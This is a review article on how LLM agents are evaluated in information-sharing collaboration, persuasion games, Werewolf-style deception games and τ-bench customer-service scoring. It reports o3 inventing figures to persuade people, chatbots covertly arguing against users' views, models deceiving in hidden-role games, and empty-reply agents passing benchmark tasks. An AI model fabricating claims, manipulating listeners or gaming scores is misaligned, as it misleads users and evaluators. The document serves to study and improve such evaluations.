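| Volunteer facts but not ask | 37% | 65% |
| Neither | 38% | 54% |

Asking was more useful than volunteering. Without the checker, 79% of the facts that agents volunteered under the third rule were redundant, because an agent has to guess what its partner is missing unless the partner asks. Pairs in which one agent could only volunteer facts and the other could only ask and answer also did badly, succeeding 41% of the time even with the checker. The second agent's rules stayed private because the first agent never asked and the second never volunteered anything.

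But questions can also be too narrow. In some of the TeamGym problems, a coordinating agent decided who should speak and what to ask. When one participant had nearly all the key facts, the coordinator's specific questions often drew out only some of them. For the two Qwen models tested on finance problems, letting everyone speak in turn worked better than using a coordinator, by 31 points when the facts were concentrated in one participant and by 18 when they were spread evenly.

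Some agents did surprisingly well in the Einstein puzzles without talking at all. Llama 3.1 8B, acting without step-by-step reasoning, solved 85% of the games this way, or 94% with the checker. Peng and colleagues attribute this to repeated attempts and to patterns the model had memorised in training. A puzzle that lets agents try one bin after another partly tests persistence, even if neither agent has enough information to deduce the answer.

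Thirty people then played with the trained agents. They succeeded in 92% of games with a partner that could ask for and volunteer facts, and in 91% with a silent one. Games took almost the same number of steps with either partner. But the silent partner made 3.6 rejected placements per game instead of 1.9, and people found it more confusing. They still sent it messages about as often as they did to the partner that answered. A benchmark that counted only finished games would score the two agents almost the same.

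### Can somebody chair the discussion?

If agents fail mainly because they don't bring up private facts, a chairperson might help. Babu and colleagues built one, called Consilience. After each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. The controller, acting as chair, uses these reports and the transcript to estimate how uncertain the group is, how much its members disagree, whether the last message added anything new, and whether the group is becoming confident too soon. It then either asks the agent that disagrees most with the group to challenge the leading option or explain a disagreement, or asks the agent that has spoken least to give a new fact or share evidence.

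The simplest controller follows fixed rules, such as asking for a challenge when confidence is high but recent evidence is weak. Across 15 models on HiddenBench, it raised the average score from 28.5% in ordinary discussion to 84.3%. Agents that had all the facts but voted without discussion scored 73.1%. This doesn't show that splitting up information helps, because the groups with the controller had several rounds to reason about the evidence.

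Babu and colleagues also add a statistical guarantee. Before each request, the system can simulate the alternatives and reject a choice that falls too far short of the best one. The guarantee is that the controller's proposals will pass this check with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It applies to one step at a time and concerns the system's own measure of a good discussion, so it doesn't ensure a correct answer. The 84.3% average came from runs without this guarantee. When the researchers removed the four requests one at a time, accuracy fell most without the one that brings in quiet agents, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from ordinary good chairing.

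Consilience also makes the task easier by prompting agents for facts that nobody has shared yet, which reveals that such facts exist. In the original HiddenBench set-up, realising this is part of the challenge.

Training can teach some of the same behaviour. Park and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on team problems from finance, rewarding only the quality of the final decision. On one set of problems, its score rose from 22% to 41%. Across two sets, the share of discussions in which every agent spoke rose from 62% to 87%, although the reward did not depend on this. The model had mainly learned to hold a better discussion. When the researchers swapped parts of the old and new runs, using the trained agents' discussions improved decisions by about 7 points, but using the trained model to make the final decision had no clear effect.

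### Why not just share everything?

When each agent holds only a few short, harmless facts, such as eight sentences of information, the right solution is to have every agent send its partners everything it knows. This nearly eliminated failures in HiddenBench, and GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 did it unprompted in AsymPuzl.

The agents do have to share the facts themselves and not just their conclusions. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly estimates a 50% chance that the order was right, whatever it has seen. Exchanging those estimates leaves the probability at 50%, while exchanging the connector types settles the question. In their experiment with more complicated orders, combining the agents' probabilities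 gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, and sharing the specifications gave it in all 60. Probabilities are enough in other situations, such as when several agents have independent sensor readings of the same machine.

Sharing everything takes much more communication than necessary when one agent has far more information than the other needs. Suppose one agent has a manual with a yes-or-no entry for each of 1,024 error codes, and its partner knows which code has come up. If the partner speaks first, it needs 10 bits to name the code, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the answer takes one more. If the agent with the manual has to speak first, it must send roughly 1,024 bits to be sure of including the right entry.

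Chu and Shen tested smaller manuals with messages limited to 64 tokens. Two Qwen models answered all 100 questions when the partner asked first, but only 74 when the manual's owner had to send entries without knowing the question. A compact code removed this difference by fitting the whole manual into the limit. With 1,024 entries, the coded manual needed a limit of 256 tokens, and the larger Qwen model got 3 of 25 answers wrong. It got all 25 right when allowed eight times as much reasoning, so sending the whole manual had moved some of the work from the sender to the reader. Asking first can also fail. A small Gemma model left the error code out of its question in 32 of 50 exchanges.

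Extra messages can hurt a team even when its members have shared every necessary fact. In 44 tax problems studied by Park and colleagues, some team members had long source documents but no key facts. They sent messages anyway, and the teams succeeded only 21% of the time. When the researchers deleted those messages, kept the ones with the key facts unchanged, and had the model decide again, success rose to 69%. Longer messages help only up to a point. On two sets of legal problems, raising GPT-5.5's limit from 32 to 128 tokens per message increased success from 55% to 79%, but raising it to 256 added nothing.

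Sharing everything also spreads mistakes. In *Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents pool medical or disaster reports, but one agent has misleading evidence and the shared notes also contain false statements. Teams answered 64.7% of the questions correctly on average, but identified the unreliable agent only 14.3% of the time and scored 43.1% for the accuracy of their final notes. Many questions didn't depend on the false statements. The errors mattered later, when models used the notes for broader tasks. When models wrote clinical plans from notes that still contained errors, 43% of the plans conflicted with those based on the correct information. A final-answer benchmark would miss these errors because the first answer was often right.

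Confidentiality can rule out full sharing. A hospital's agent may need to tell a pharmacy about a patient's allergy but not her psychiatric history, and a company's agent may work with a supplier on a delivery date while hiding its budget. The collaboration tests described here contain no facts that an agent should keep from its partner, so an agent could get a perfect score by revealing everything it knows, which would be a serious fault in either job.

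## How is persuasion tested when the listener's beliefs and wants are hidden?

Unlike the partners in the collaboration tests, a persuader may lose by telling the listener everything, because some facts help the case and others hurt it. Which facts help depends on the listener's existing beliefs and wants, which the persuader usually can't see.

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about other people's beliefs and wishes. In the classic test, a child hears a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and someone moves it to a box without her seeing. The child then has to say where Sally will look for it. Language models have done well on many questions of this kind, but these are single-turn tests in which the model only predicts what a character will do. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced MindGames, a game in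 which the player has to find out what someone thinks and then change their mind.

### Three proposals and nine facts

In each game, a persuader and a listener discuss three proposals, A, B and C. For example, the proposals might be plans for a school's lunch menu, each of which raises, lowers or has no effect on the school's budget, the students' choice of meals and animal welfare. The persuader knows all nine of these facts and wants the listener to choose A. The listener knows only five and starts out preferring C, but would choose B if it knew all nine. It will choose A only if it learns two particular facts and doesn't learn too much about B.

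Suppose the listener likes all three things equally. A proposal gains a point for each thing the listener knows it improves and loses a point for each thing the listener knows it harms. One such game might go like this:

| What the persuader has disclosed | A | B | C | Listener's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A gives students more choice | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (in a tie, the listener keeps the earlier choice) |
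| A gives students more choice, and C costs the school money | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Everything | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

Praising A is therefore not enough, and disclosing everything makes B the winner. If the listener disliked giving students more choice, the two disclosures that win this game would fail.

The game has two conditions. In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the listener knows and likes, and could win with a single message. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to ask for this information. Comparing the two separates skill at drawing out information from the rest of the task, as with the matched conditions described earlier.

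In the first experiments, the listener is a program called the rational bot. GPT-4o checks whether each message states a fact about the proposals or asks what the bot knows or likes, and fixed rules determine the bot's response. The bot believes every fact it is told, answers questions truthfully and never volunteers anything. It always chooses the proposal with the most points, and rhetoric has no effect on it.

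A persuader who disclosed facts at random would rarely win. Suppose two of the nine facts are necessary, two others ruin the case for A and the other five don't matter. After *n* random picks, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is

(7ⁿ − 2 × 6ⁿ + 5ⁿ) / 9ⁿ.

7ⁿ is the number of pick sequences that avoid both ruinous facts, and the other two terms together subtract those that miss a necessary fact. The chance peaks at 7.5% with six picks.

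### What happened against the bot

In their 2026 paper, Moore and colleagues compared o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, with 124 people. o3 won 65% of its games when it could see the bot's beliefs and wants, and 6% when it couldn't. People won 22% and 29%, respectively. So o3 was much better than people at working out which facts to disclose, but when it had to find out what the bot wanted, it did no better than random disclosure.

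o3 did ask questions. In the hidden condition, it averaged 4.7 questions and 5.3 disclosures per game, while people averaged 6.1 questions and 2.5 disclosures. But a persuader can't take a fact back, so questions are worth less after the disclosures than before them. In one game about AI policy, o3 spent three messages praising proposal A for speeding up development and raising public trust. In the fourth, it asked whether the bot liked those things, and the bot disliked both.

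In the 2025 paper, o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model, had a similar habit. It disclosed 2.3 facts on average in its first message, while people disclosed 0.5. People won 20% of games by the third message and 29% by the eighth, while the models did about as well with one message as with eight.

Moore and colleagues then tested several changes to the hidden game, with 20 games for each. A hint that o1-preview might ask about the bot's preferences made little difference. Showing it one well-played game raised its success from 20% to 60%. Making it choose between asking and telling on every turn raised its success to 80%, about the same as when it could see the bot's beliefs and wants. o1-preview could do each step of the task, but it did not ask first on its own. The models without extended reasoning, GPT-4o and two Llama models, also asked more questions after these changes but won no more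 often, so they had trouble both asking questions and using the answers.

People did no better when they could see the bot's beliefs and wants, which is a little strange. The task is hard to follow, with up to 17 pieces of information to track, and the researchers suspect that some participants never fully understood the instructions. Some people lost every game and others won every game, so the average of 29% doesn't describe a typical player well.

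### What happened with human listeners

For the next two experiments, Moore and colleagues replaced the bot with people. In Experiment 2, the listeners played a role, using an assigned list of likes and dislikes and earning a dollar whenever they chose the proposal that best fit the list. In Experiment 3, they followed their own views, which the researchers had estimated with a survey, so a persuader could also win by changing what the listener cared about.

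| Listener | Persuader | Wins, mind hidden | Wins, mind revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | People | 29% of 202 games | 22% of 199 |
| Bot | o3 | 6% of about 200 | 65% of about 200 |
| Person playing a role | People | 34% of 44 | 35% of 62 |
| Person playing a role | o3 | 51% of 43 | 66% of 35 |
| Person with their own views | People | 37% of 57 | 54% of 48 |
| Person with their own views | o3 | 43% of 23 | 94% of 18 |

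With human listeners, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders in the hidden condition, though its small leads could be due to chance. In the revealed condition, its lead was clear when listeners played a role (p = 0.005). When listeners held their own views, o3 won 17 of 18 games, but that lead just missed the usual significance threshold after correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.051).

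The samples are small because the researchers discarded many games. Of the 413 role-play games, 47 were never finished, and in another 182 the listener's first choice did not fit the assigned preferences. In Experiment 3, they discarded 276 of 422 games for the same two reasons. Listeners made their first choice before the conversation began, so the persuaders could not have influenced whether it fit. When the researchers added back the discarded games that had been finished, o3 still led in the revealed condition in both experiments, and in Experiment 3 it also beat people in the hidden condition. But some listeners in the added games may have preferred A from the start, so these games are weaker evidence of persuasion.

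o3 persuaded half of the role-players in the hidden condition while hardly asking them anything. It averaged 0.4 questions per game and 4.4 disclosures, compared with 1.6 questions and 1.9 disclosures for people.

### Scoring the same conversations again

These results could mean that o3 understood people better than it understood the bot. To check, the researchers calculated what the bot would have chosen if it had heard the facts that persuaders told each human listener.

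In the hidden role-play games, the success rate fell from 51% to 2% for o3 and from 34% to 2% for people. In the revealed games, it fell from 66% to 17% for o3 and from 35% to 0% for people. In Experiment 3, with both conditions combined, it fell from 66% to 12% for o3 and from 45% to 4% for people.

Most of the successes must therefore have come from something other than disclosing the right facts to the right listener. A benchmark that recorded only the listener's final choice would have scored o3 at 51%, and a reader might have concluded that o3 was good at working out what people want. A reader could make the same mistake about the human persuaders, who had tailored their disclosures to the bot but seem to have mostly stopped doing so when the listener was a person.

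Some of the other reasons for success are harmless. When proposals tie, the bot keeps its first choice, while a person may switch as a favour to the persuader. In 20% of the role-play games, the listener's choice differed from the bot's but was worth the same on the facts disclosed. In another 19%, the listener's choice was better than the bot's once all nine facts were counted, and it was never worse. Trusting the persuader can lead to a better choice. In the school example, a listener who switches from C to A only because the persuader recommends it moves from a proposal really worth 0 to one worth 1.

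Other reasons are less harmless. Persuaders in the game learned only whether each proposal raised or lowered something, but o3 made up details. It told one listener that extra menu options would waste 15% to 20% of the food, and another that 2% of an ocean energy project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp beds and coral. It had also invented numbers with the bot, which ignored them. When the listener is a person, a score based on the final choice gives an invented detail the same credit as a true one.

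The rescoring depends on GPT-4o detecting each disclosure. In a check of 74 messages, a human reader found disclosures in 34, and GPT-4o missed 8 of those. If it caught about three quarters of the facts, it would still catch both necessary ones 58% of the time, so its errors can't explain a fall from 51% to 2%.

### Was the bot too unhelpful?

Unlike the bot, a human listener might reveal a preference unprompted, for example by asking which menu is best for animals. Moore and colleagues accept that the bot breaks the normal rules of conversation and may disadvantage a persuader who relies on cooperative partners.

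This can't be the whole explanation, because people won 29% of the time against the same bot. The rescoring also counts against it. If o3 had needed only a few hints from a helpful listener, those hints should have led it to the right facts, which would have convinced the bot.

But the objection does limit what the 6% means, because it measures only how well o3 persuades someone who reveals nothing unless asked. That is a reasonable model of a wary buyer, or of the τ-bench customer told to volunteer nothing, but a poor model of a friendly chat. The revealed condition is like persuading a listener who hides nothing. Most real listeners fall somewhere in between, so a bot that volunteers some of its preferences would be useful to add.

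The 6% result is also weak evidence about today's models, because o3 is more than a year and a half old and a single example game tripled its predecessor's success rate.

### Tests of real opinions and donations

Researchers have tested whether newer models can change real opinions and behaviour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

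The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, had paid research time and earned bonuses for success. They moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points further. Debaters who returned after about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, still trailed it by 4.1 points.

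For the donation experiment, the researchers hired 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After talking with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, each listener could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. Donations are in one respect a better measure than opinion ratings, because a listener who only wants to please the researchers has to give up money to do so. But giving away part of an unexpected bonus is still easier than giving money one already had.

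The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can say. The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well (R² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit). The number of accurate claims predicted it less well (R² = 0.75). Listeners could hardly tell which persuaders were making false claims.

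This closely resembles o3's approach in MindGames, where it told people a lot and asked them little. Paying attention to the listener did not seem to help the human persuaders either. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. But Hackenburg and colleagues did not vary what the persuaders knew about their listeners, so their experiments can't show whether a persuader with more private information would have done better.

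More claims may not always be more persuasive. In MindGames, the number of facts a persuader disclosed did not predict success with human listeners, although only nine facts were available. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested several versions of an AI that talks people out of conspiracy beliefs. Asking it to be brief halved the length of its replies and cut its claims by about a third, with no clear loss of effect. The only change that clearly weakened the effect was telling the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. A persuader may need some facts but not dozens. That would fit both sets of results, because the speed limit in the debating experiment cut claims by two thirds.

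*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models on political topics in two experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

### How long the effect lasts, and whether the conversation happens at all

All these tests measure the listener soon after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their listeners again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

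A persuasion experiment also guarantees the persuader a willing listener and a topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) removed that guarantee in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

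Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. Covert arguments aren't necessarily weaker, since a chatbot that waits for a topic to come up may get few chances to argue. The researchers conclude that experiments with assigned conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through a debate. The comparison also shows that a score from an assigned conversation is a poor guide to what the same model would do in ordinary use. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that the large effects in studies have not shown up in the real world.

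### Hidden-role games and what a win hides

In MindGames, the persuader has a preference that the listener might not share. Hidden-role games also give some players a reason to lie. In Werewolf, also called Mafia, a few players are secretly werewolves and know each other's roles. They kill a player each night. By day everyone talks and votes on whom to expel, and the other players, called villagers, win if all the werewolves are expelled. Researchers often use such games to test language models, and the simplest score is how often each side wins.

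A win rate may depend more on the rules than on anyone's persuasion. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, had copies of Llama 3.2 play 1,100 games of Among Us, a similar game with impostors on a spaceship. The honest crew won much less often when there were more impostors, and more often when it expelled more players. How much the agents talked made almost no difference to who won.

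The researchers also had Gemini sort the agents' deceptive statements by type. It classed 91% as vague or evasive and only 2% as outright falsehoods, and no type predicted who won. These results may reflect Llama 3.2 more than deception in general. The model is old and fairly weak, and the classifier found the same pattern in the honest crew, so much of the vagueness could just be how the model talks.

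*WOLF* labels individual statements to separate lying from lie detection. Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) ran 100 games of Werewolf in which each speaker privately reported whether its statement was deceptive and the other players privately judged it. The werewolves won 70 games, the villagers won 10, and 20 had no winner. The werewolves may have lied well, or the villagers may have been bad at spotting lies. The labels suggest the second explanation, because the listeners' judgements matched the speakers' own reports only 52% of the time.

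This is a good design, but the labels are doubtful. Speakers marked about 70% of all statements as deceptive, so a listener who distrusted everything would have scored about 70%. Villagers, who have no role to hide, marked 71% of their own statements as deceptive, often because they had held something back. The paper also reports that werewolves deceived 31% of the time in its summary, but 76% in its table of roles. It would be safer to start with claims the game can check, such as a player's claim to be the doctor.

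Another approach is to test whether an outside reader can spot the liars. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, gave GPT-4-Turbo transcripts of 35 Mafia games played by GPT-4o and 28 played by people. It correctly named at least one of the two mafia members in 52% of the AI games and 59% of the human ones, compared with about 38% and 40% for random guessing. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o deceives better than people do. But the difference is small, and the transcripts are hard to compare because GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words and people's averaged 6. A whole AI game contained roughly 70 times as much text. GPT-4-Turbo may have done worse on the AI games because of their length or style, not because GPT-4o lied better.

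### Measuring belief before and after a message

Persuasion can be measured more directly by asking what the listener believes before and after each message. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, using 1,224 messages from recorded Werewolf games. In each message, one player accused another or voiced suspicion of them. The researchers had 40 open-weight models read each game as one of the villagers. Before each message, the model rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely on the werewolves' side). Afterward, it reported how far each belief had shifted.

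When a model already trusted the accuser, its suspicion of the accused rose by 0.94 points if the accuser was a villager and by 0.96 if the accuser was on the werewolves' side. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models accept accusations too easily from players they trust. I think it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a villager can't see anyone's role. Even an ideal reasoner would react in much the same way to two accusers it trusted equally, and its mistake would have been trusting the wrong player earlier.

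The cases where the model distrusted the accuser provide better evidence of gullibility. Suspicion of the accused still rose on average, by 0.33 points when the accuser was a villager and by 0.14 when the accuser was on the werewolves' side. Models with at least 30 billion parameters mostly avoided this error. When they distrusted an accuser who was on the werewolves' side, they became slightly less suspicious of the accused and more suspicious of the accuser. A win rate would not have shown this difference, because it doesn't record whom a player believed or why.

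These measurements cover only the listener's side, and because the transcripts are fixed, a model can't ask the accuser for evidence.

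## How can success be read from the simulator's state?

Researchers have to ask a listener whether a message changed her mind, but many other tasks leave a record that code can check. For example, a program can look for a refund in a shop's records. State-based scoring, which relies on such records, is inexpensive and always gives the same result for the same record, but a badly chosen check can pass an agent that does nothing.

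### How τ-bench scores a conversation

In τ-bench, the user can't see the shop's or airline's database, and the agent can't see the user's instruction. For each task, the designers wrote down the changes a correct agent would make. Code applies these changes to a fresh copy of the database to produce the expected final state.

The score for an episode is the product of two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

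reward = *r*(state) × *r*(output).

The state check passes if the final database is identical to the expected one. The output check passes if the agent's messages contain certain strings, such as a price the customer asked for.

In one retail task, a customer wants to return a water bottle from an order she has received, and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's rules allow a return or an exchange on that order, but not both. If she can have only one, she is instructed to ask how much each would save her and choose the one that saves more.

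Suppose the return would save her $54 and the exchange $42. The agent has to find the cheapest bed and chair, work out both amounts, explain that she must choose, and file the return. The state check fails if the agent files the exchange, and the output check fails if it files the return without ever mentioning the $42. The agent can otherwise choose the wording and order of the conversation, so an agent that filed the return without waiting for her approval would also pass.

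### Succeeding every time

A shop's agent may handle the same kind of request thousands of times, so its consistency matters as well as its average success rate. The measure pass^k is the chance that all *k* independent runs of a task succeed. If an agent succeeds in 80% of runs of a task, its pass^4 for that task is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

Researchers don't know the true success rate, so they run each task *n* times, count the successes *c*, and calculate

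pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded.

Suppose researchers run the 80% task five times to estimate pass^4. There is a 33% chance that all five runs succeed, which gives an estimate of 100%. There is a 41% chance that exactly four succeed, which gives an estimate of 20%, because only one of the five possible groups of four contains no failure. With fewer successes, the estimate is zero. Weighted by their probabilities, these estimates average 41%, the correct value. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would overestimate pass^4 on average.

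A benchmark's pass^4 also depends on how failures are spread across tasks. With an average success rate of 80%, pass^4 is 41% if the agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task, but 80% if it always succeeds on four fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of runs on the retail tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been 2%, so it must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

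A consistent agent isn't necessarily a competent one, since an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent but has a pass^k of zero. On Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaderboard, an agent that solved 32% of tasks scored 0.69 for getting the same outcome every time, while one that solved 78.5% scored 0.50.

Pass@k looks similar to pass^k, but it is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), which tests agents that build on-screen forms for their users, reports Pass@3. An agent with an 80% success rate would score 99% on Pass@3 and 51% on pass^3. Pass@3 makes sense when somebody can inspect three attempts and keep the best, which an airline passenger can't do with a booking.

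### When the customer can act too

In the telecom tasks of τ²-Bench, the customer's mock phone has 30 functions. Half of them read something, such as the status bar, and half change something, such as airplane mode. The agent has 13 functions for the company's records but can't operate the phone.

Barres and colleagues build these tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with code that creates it, steps that repair it, and assertions, which are conditions the final state must meet. For example, code might switch on airplane mode, the repair would be to switch it off, and the assertion would be that the phone has service. They combined faults from 15 groups to generate 2,285 tasks and chose a balanced set of 114. A program confirms that the repair steps solve each task and that the task stays unsolved until every step is complete.

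The score depends on what the customer does to her phone, so the agent's instructions have to be clear enough for her to follow, even though nobody grades their wording. To measure how much harder this makes the task, the researchers also tested the agent without a customer, giving it all the tools and a written summary of the problem. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower when it had to guide a customer, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. With a customer, both models almost always failed tasks that needed more than seven actions. Long tasks were also hard without a customer, so communication was only part of the problem.

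### Where scores stand now

Those results are from early 2025, when GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 now leads two of LLM Stats' public rankings, *Tau2 Telecom* with 99.3% and *Tau2 Retail* with 91.9%. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, runs the airline tasks in the version by Barres and colleagues. Its top score on November 20, 2026 was 80.0%, for GPT-5.1. OpenRouter uses the test to compare the providers that host each model, because it considers the test too easy for comparing the models themselves.

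The banking tasks in τ³-Bench are harder. The agent has to search 698 internal documents for the right procedure, and some of its tools are mentioned only in those documents. When Sierra released the tasks in March 2026, GPT-5.2 solved about 25%, or 40% when given exactly the documents it needed. By May, GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4%, with a pass^4 of 20.6%, according to ZenML's *LLMOps database*. Qwen3.8 Max now leads Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* at 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 and roughly double the best score at release less than nine months ago.

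*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, requires a coding agent to build a customer-service agent. The coding agent gets a business's records, some existing code and a client whose requirements it has to find out. The finished agent then serves simulated customers that the coding agent has never met. The best system, Claude Opus 5 working in Claude Code, produced agents that passed 23.9% of these simulations, while an agent built by experts passed 82.2%.

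### What the environment has to record

Code can score only what the environment stores, so designers need to decide early what that will be.

Agents should make commitments through actions rather than text, as they do with binding offers in the bargaining tests. If a customer-service agent writes "I've cancelled that for you" without calling the cancellation tool, the booking remains and the episode fails.

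Hidden facts should be stored in the environment too. If the user simulator is only told that airplane mode is on, its replies might contradict this halfway through the conversation, or report that the mode was switched off when nothing had changed. With a mock phone, the simulator has to read the phone's state to answer a question about the status bar, and the scoring code can read the same state afterwards.

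A score also needs a best attainable outcome for comparison. In a price negotiation, code can calculate it from the two sides' price limits. When it can't be calculated, a strong human solution can serve as the reference. The 23.9% in *τ^τ-Bench* is better compared with the experts' 82.2% than with 100%, because nobody has shown that a perfect score is possible.

Finally, the environment should log every step as well as the final state. The airline rules in τ-bench require the passenger's agreement before a cancellation, but a cancelled booking looks the same whether or not she agreed. Researchers can also use a log to study new questions later, as they did when they replayed the facts from the human persuasion games against the rational bot's rules. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) reports separate τ²-Bench figures for the final database, the information given to the customer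 and the expected actions, which helps locate failures.

Logs can also mislead. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared the number of lookups and database changes in each τ-bench run with the number in a successful run. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing change cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%. The paper sensibly concludes that agents should ask for confirmation before changing anything. But the comparison partly reflects the scoring rule, which checks the final database against the expected one. An extra change nearly always makes the two differ, while a lookup can't alter the database.

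### An agent that does nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues reported in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (July 2025) that an agent returning empty replies could pass more than a third of τ-bench's airline tasks. An agent that recited the whole database and changed nothing could pass slightly more.

| Agent | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Returns empty replies | 38% | 6% |
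| Recites the whole database | 40% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o in 2024 | 35% | 61% |

The empty replies pass because some tasks are deliberately impossible. A passenger might want to change a ticket that the rules don't let her change. A good agent would look up the ticket, explain the rule and leave the booking alone. The expected final database is therefore the same as the original, and an agent that sends only empty replies also leaves it unchanged.

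The recital passes a few more tasks because the output check accepts the required string anywhere in the agent's messages. In 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, that string appears word for word in the database, so an agent that sends everything will include it.

GPT-4o may have refused some impossible airline requests for the right reasons, and it would have failed a task by giving in to one, so these figures don't mean that its score was inflated by 38 points. The impossible tasks test restraint, which is useful in an agent that can issue refunds. But the state check can't distinguish an agent that understood the rule from one that did nothing, and an agent that rarely acts could easily outscore a more capable one that makes mistakes when it acts.

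The simplest safeguard is to run a do-nothing agent before publishing results. Designers can also report possible and impossible tasks separately, as TERMS-Bench does for negotiations with no worthwhile deal. The do-nothing agent's incompetence would then be clear, because it would score 100% on the impossible airline tasks but at most a few percent on the rest.

A correct refusal should also require positive evidence. The log could show that the agent looked up the ticket before answering. Better still, the agent could have a tool for declining requests, with a field for the applicable rule. An idle agent would never call this tool, and an agent that refused everything would have to name the right rule each time to pass.

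### One accepted ending, or several

A state check can also fail agents that did the job properly. Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every airline and retail task in τ-bench and found that wrong answer keys limited the best possible score to roughly 70% on airline tasks and 92% on retail tasks. In one airline task, the key required the agent to give a passenger a $150 certificate for a delay. The rules allow this only if she changes or cancels her booking, which she didn't want to do, so an agent that followed the rules failed.

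Cuadron and colleagues also judged that 31 of the 50 airline user instructions and 53 of the 115 retail ones lacked detail. In one, the customer was supposed to pay with "the credit card", but she had two on file and only one matched the key. They corrected the keys, clarified the instructions, and ran three models on both versions of the airline tasks.

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
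|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 gained almost 34 points and moved from last place to first. The three original scores were close enough that their order could have been due to chance, but GPT-5's gain is far too large for that. A buyer choosing an agent from the original scores might have rejected the best of the three.

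Some of the corrected tasks accept several final states. In one booking, for example, the customer doesn't say how many bags she will check, so the new answer key allows 0, 3, 6 or 9. The telecom tasks instead test only a few conditions, so any sequence of repairs can pass as long as the phone works at the end.

But a short list of conditions misses side effects. Suppose the agent restores the customer's mobile data but also has her switch on roaming, which she doesn't need and which could cost her money on her next trip. If no assertion covers roaming, the agent passes. τ-bench compares the whole database, so it would catch an unwanted change like this in the company's records. Zhu and colleagues recommend including every valid ending and checking parts of the state that should stay the same. A designer could list the records that the agent may change, accept any valid combination of values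 in them, and require everything else to stay the same.

### Which fixes later versions adopted

In the telecom tasks, an idle agent fails automatically because the program has already confirmed that no task starts out solved. *When Interfaces Speak* also prevents idle agents from passing, by building each task around an action that updates the database. Neither approach helps with impossible requests.

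The airline and retail tasks improved more slowly. According to Cuadron and colleagues, the 2025 release of τ²-Bench still contained the errors in these tasks. For τ³-Bench in 2026, Barres and colleagues adopted corrections from Amazon, where Cuadron works, and from other outside contributors, including Anthropic. They also tightened the scoring criteria. The announcement does not mention a do-nothing baseline.

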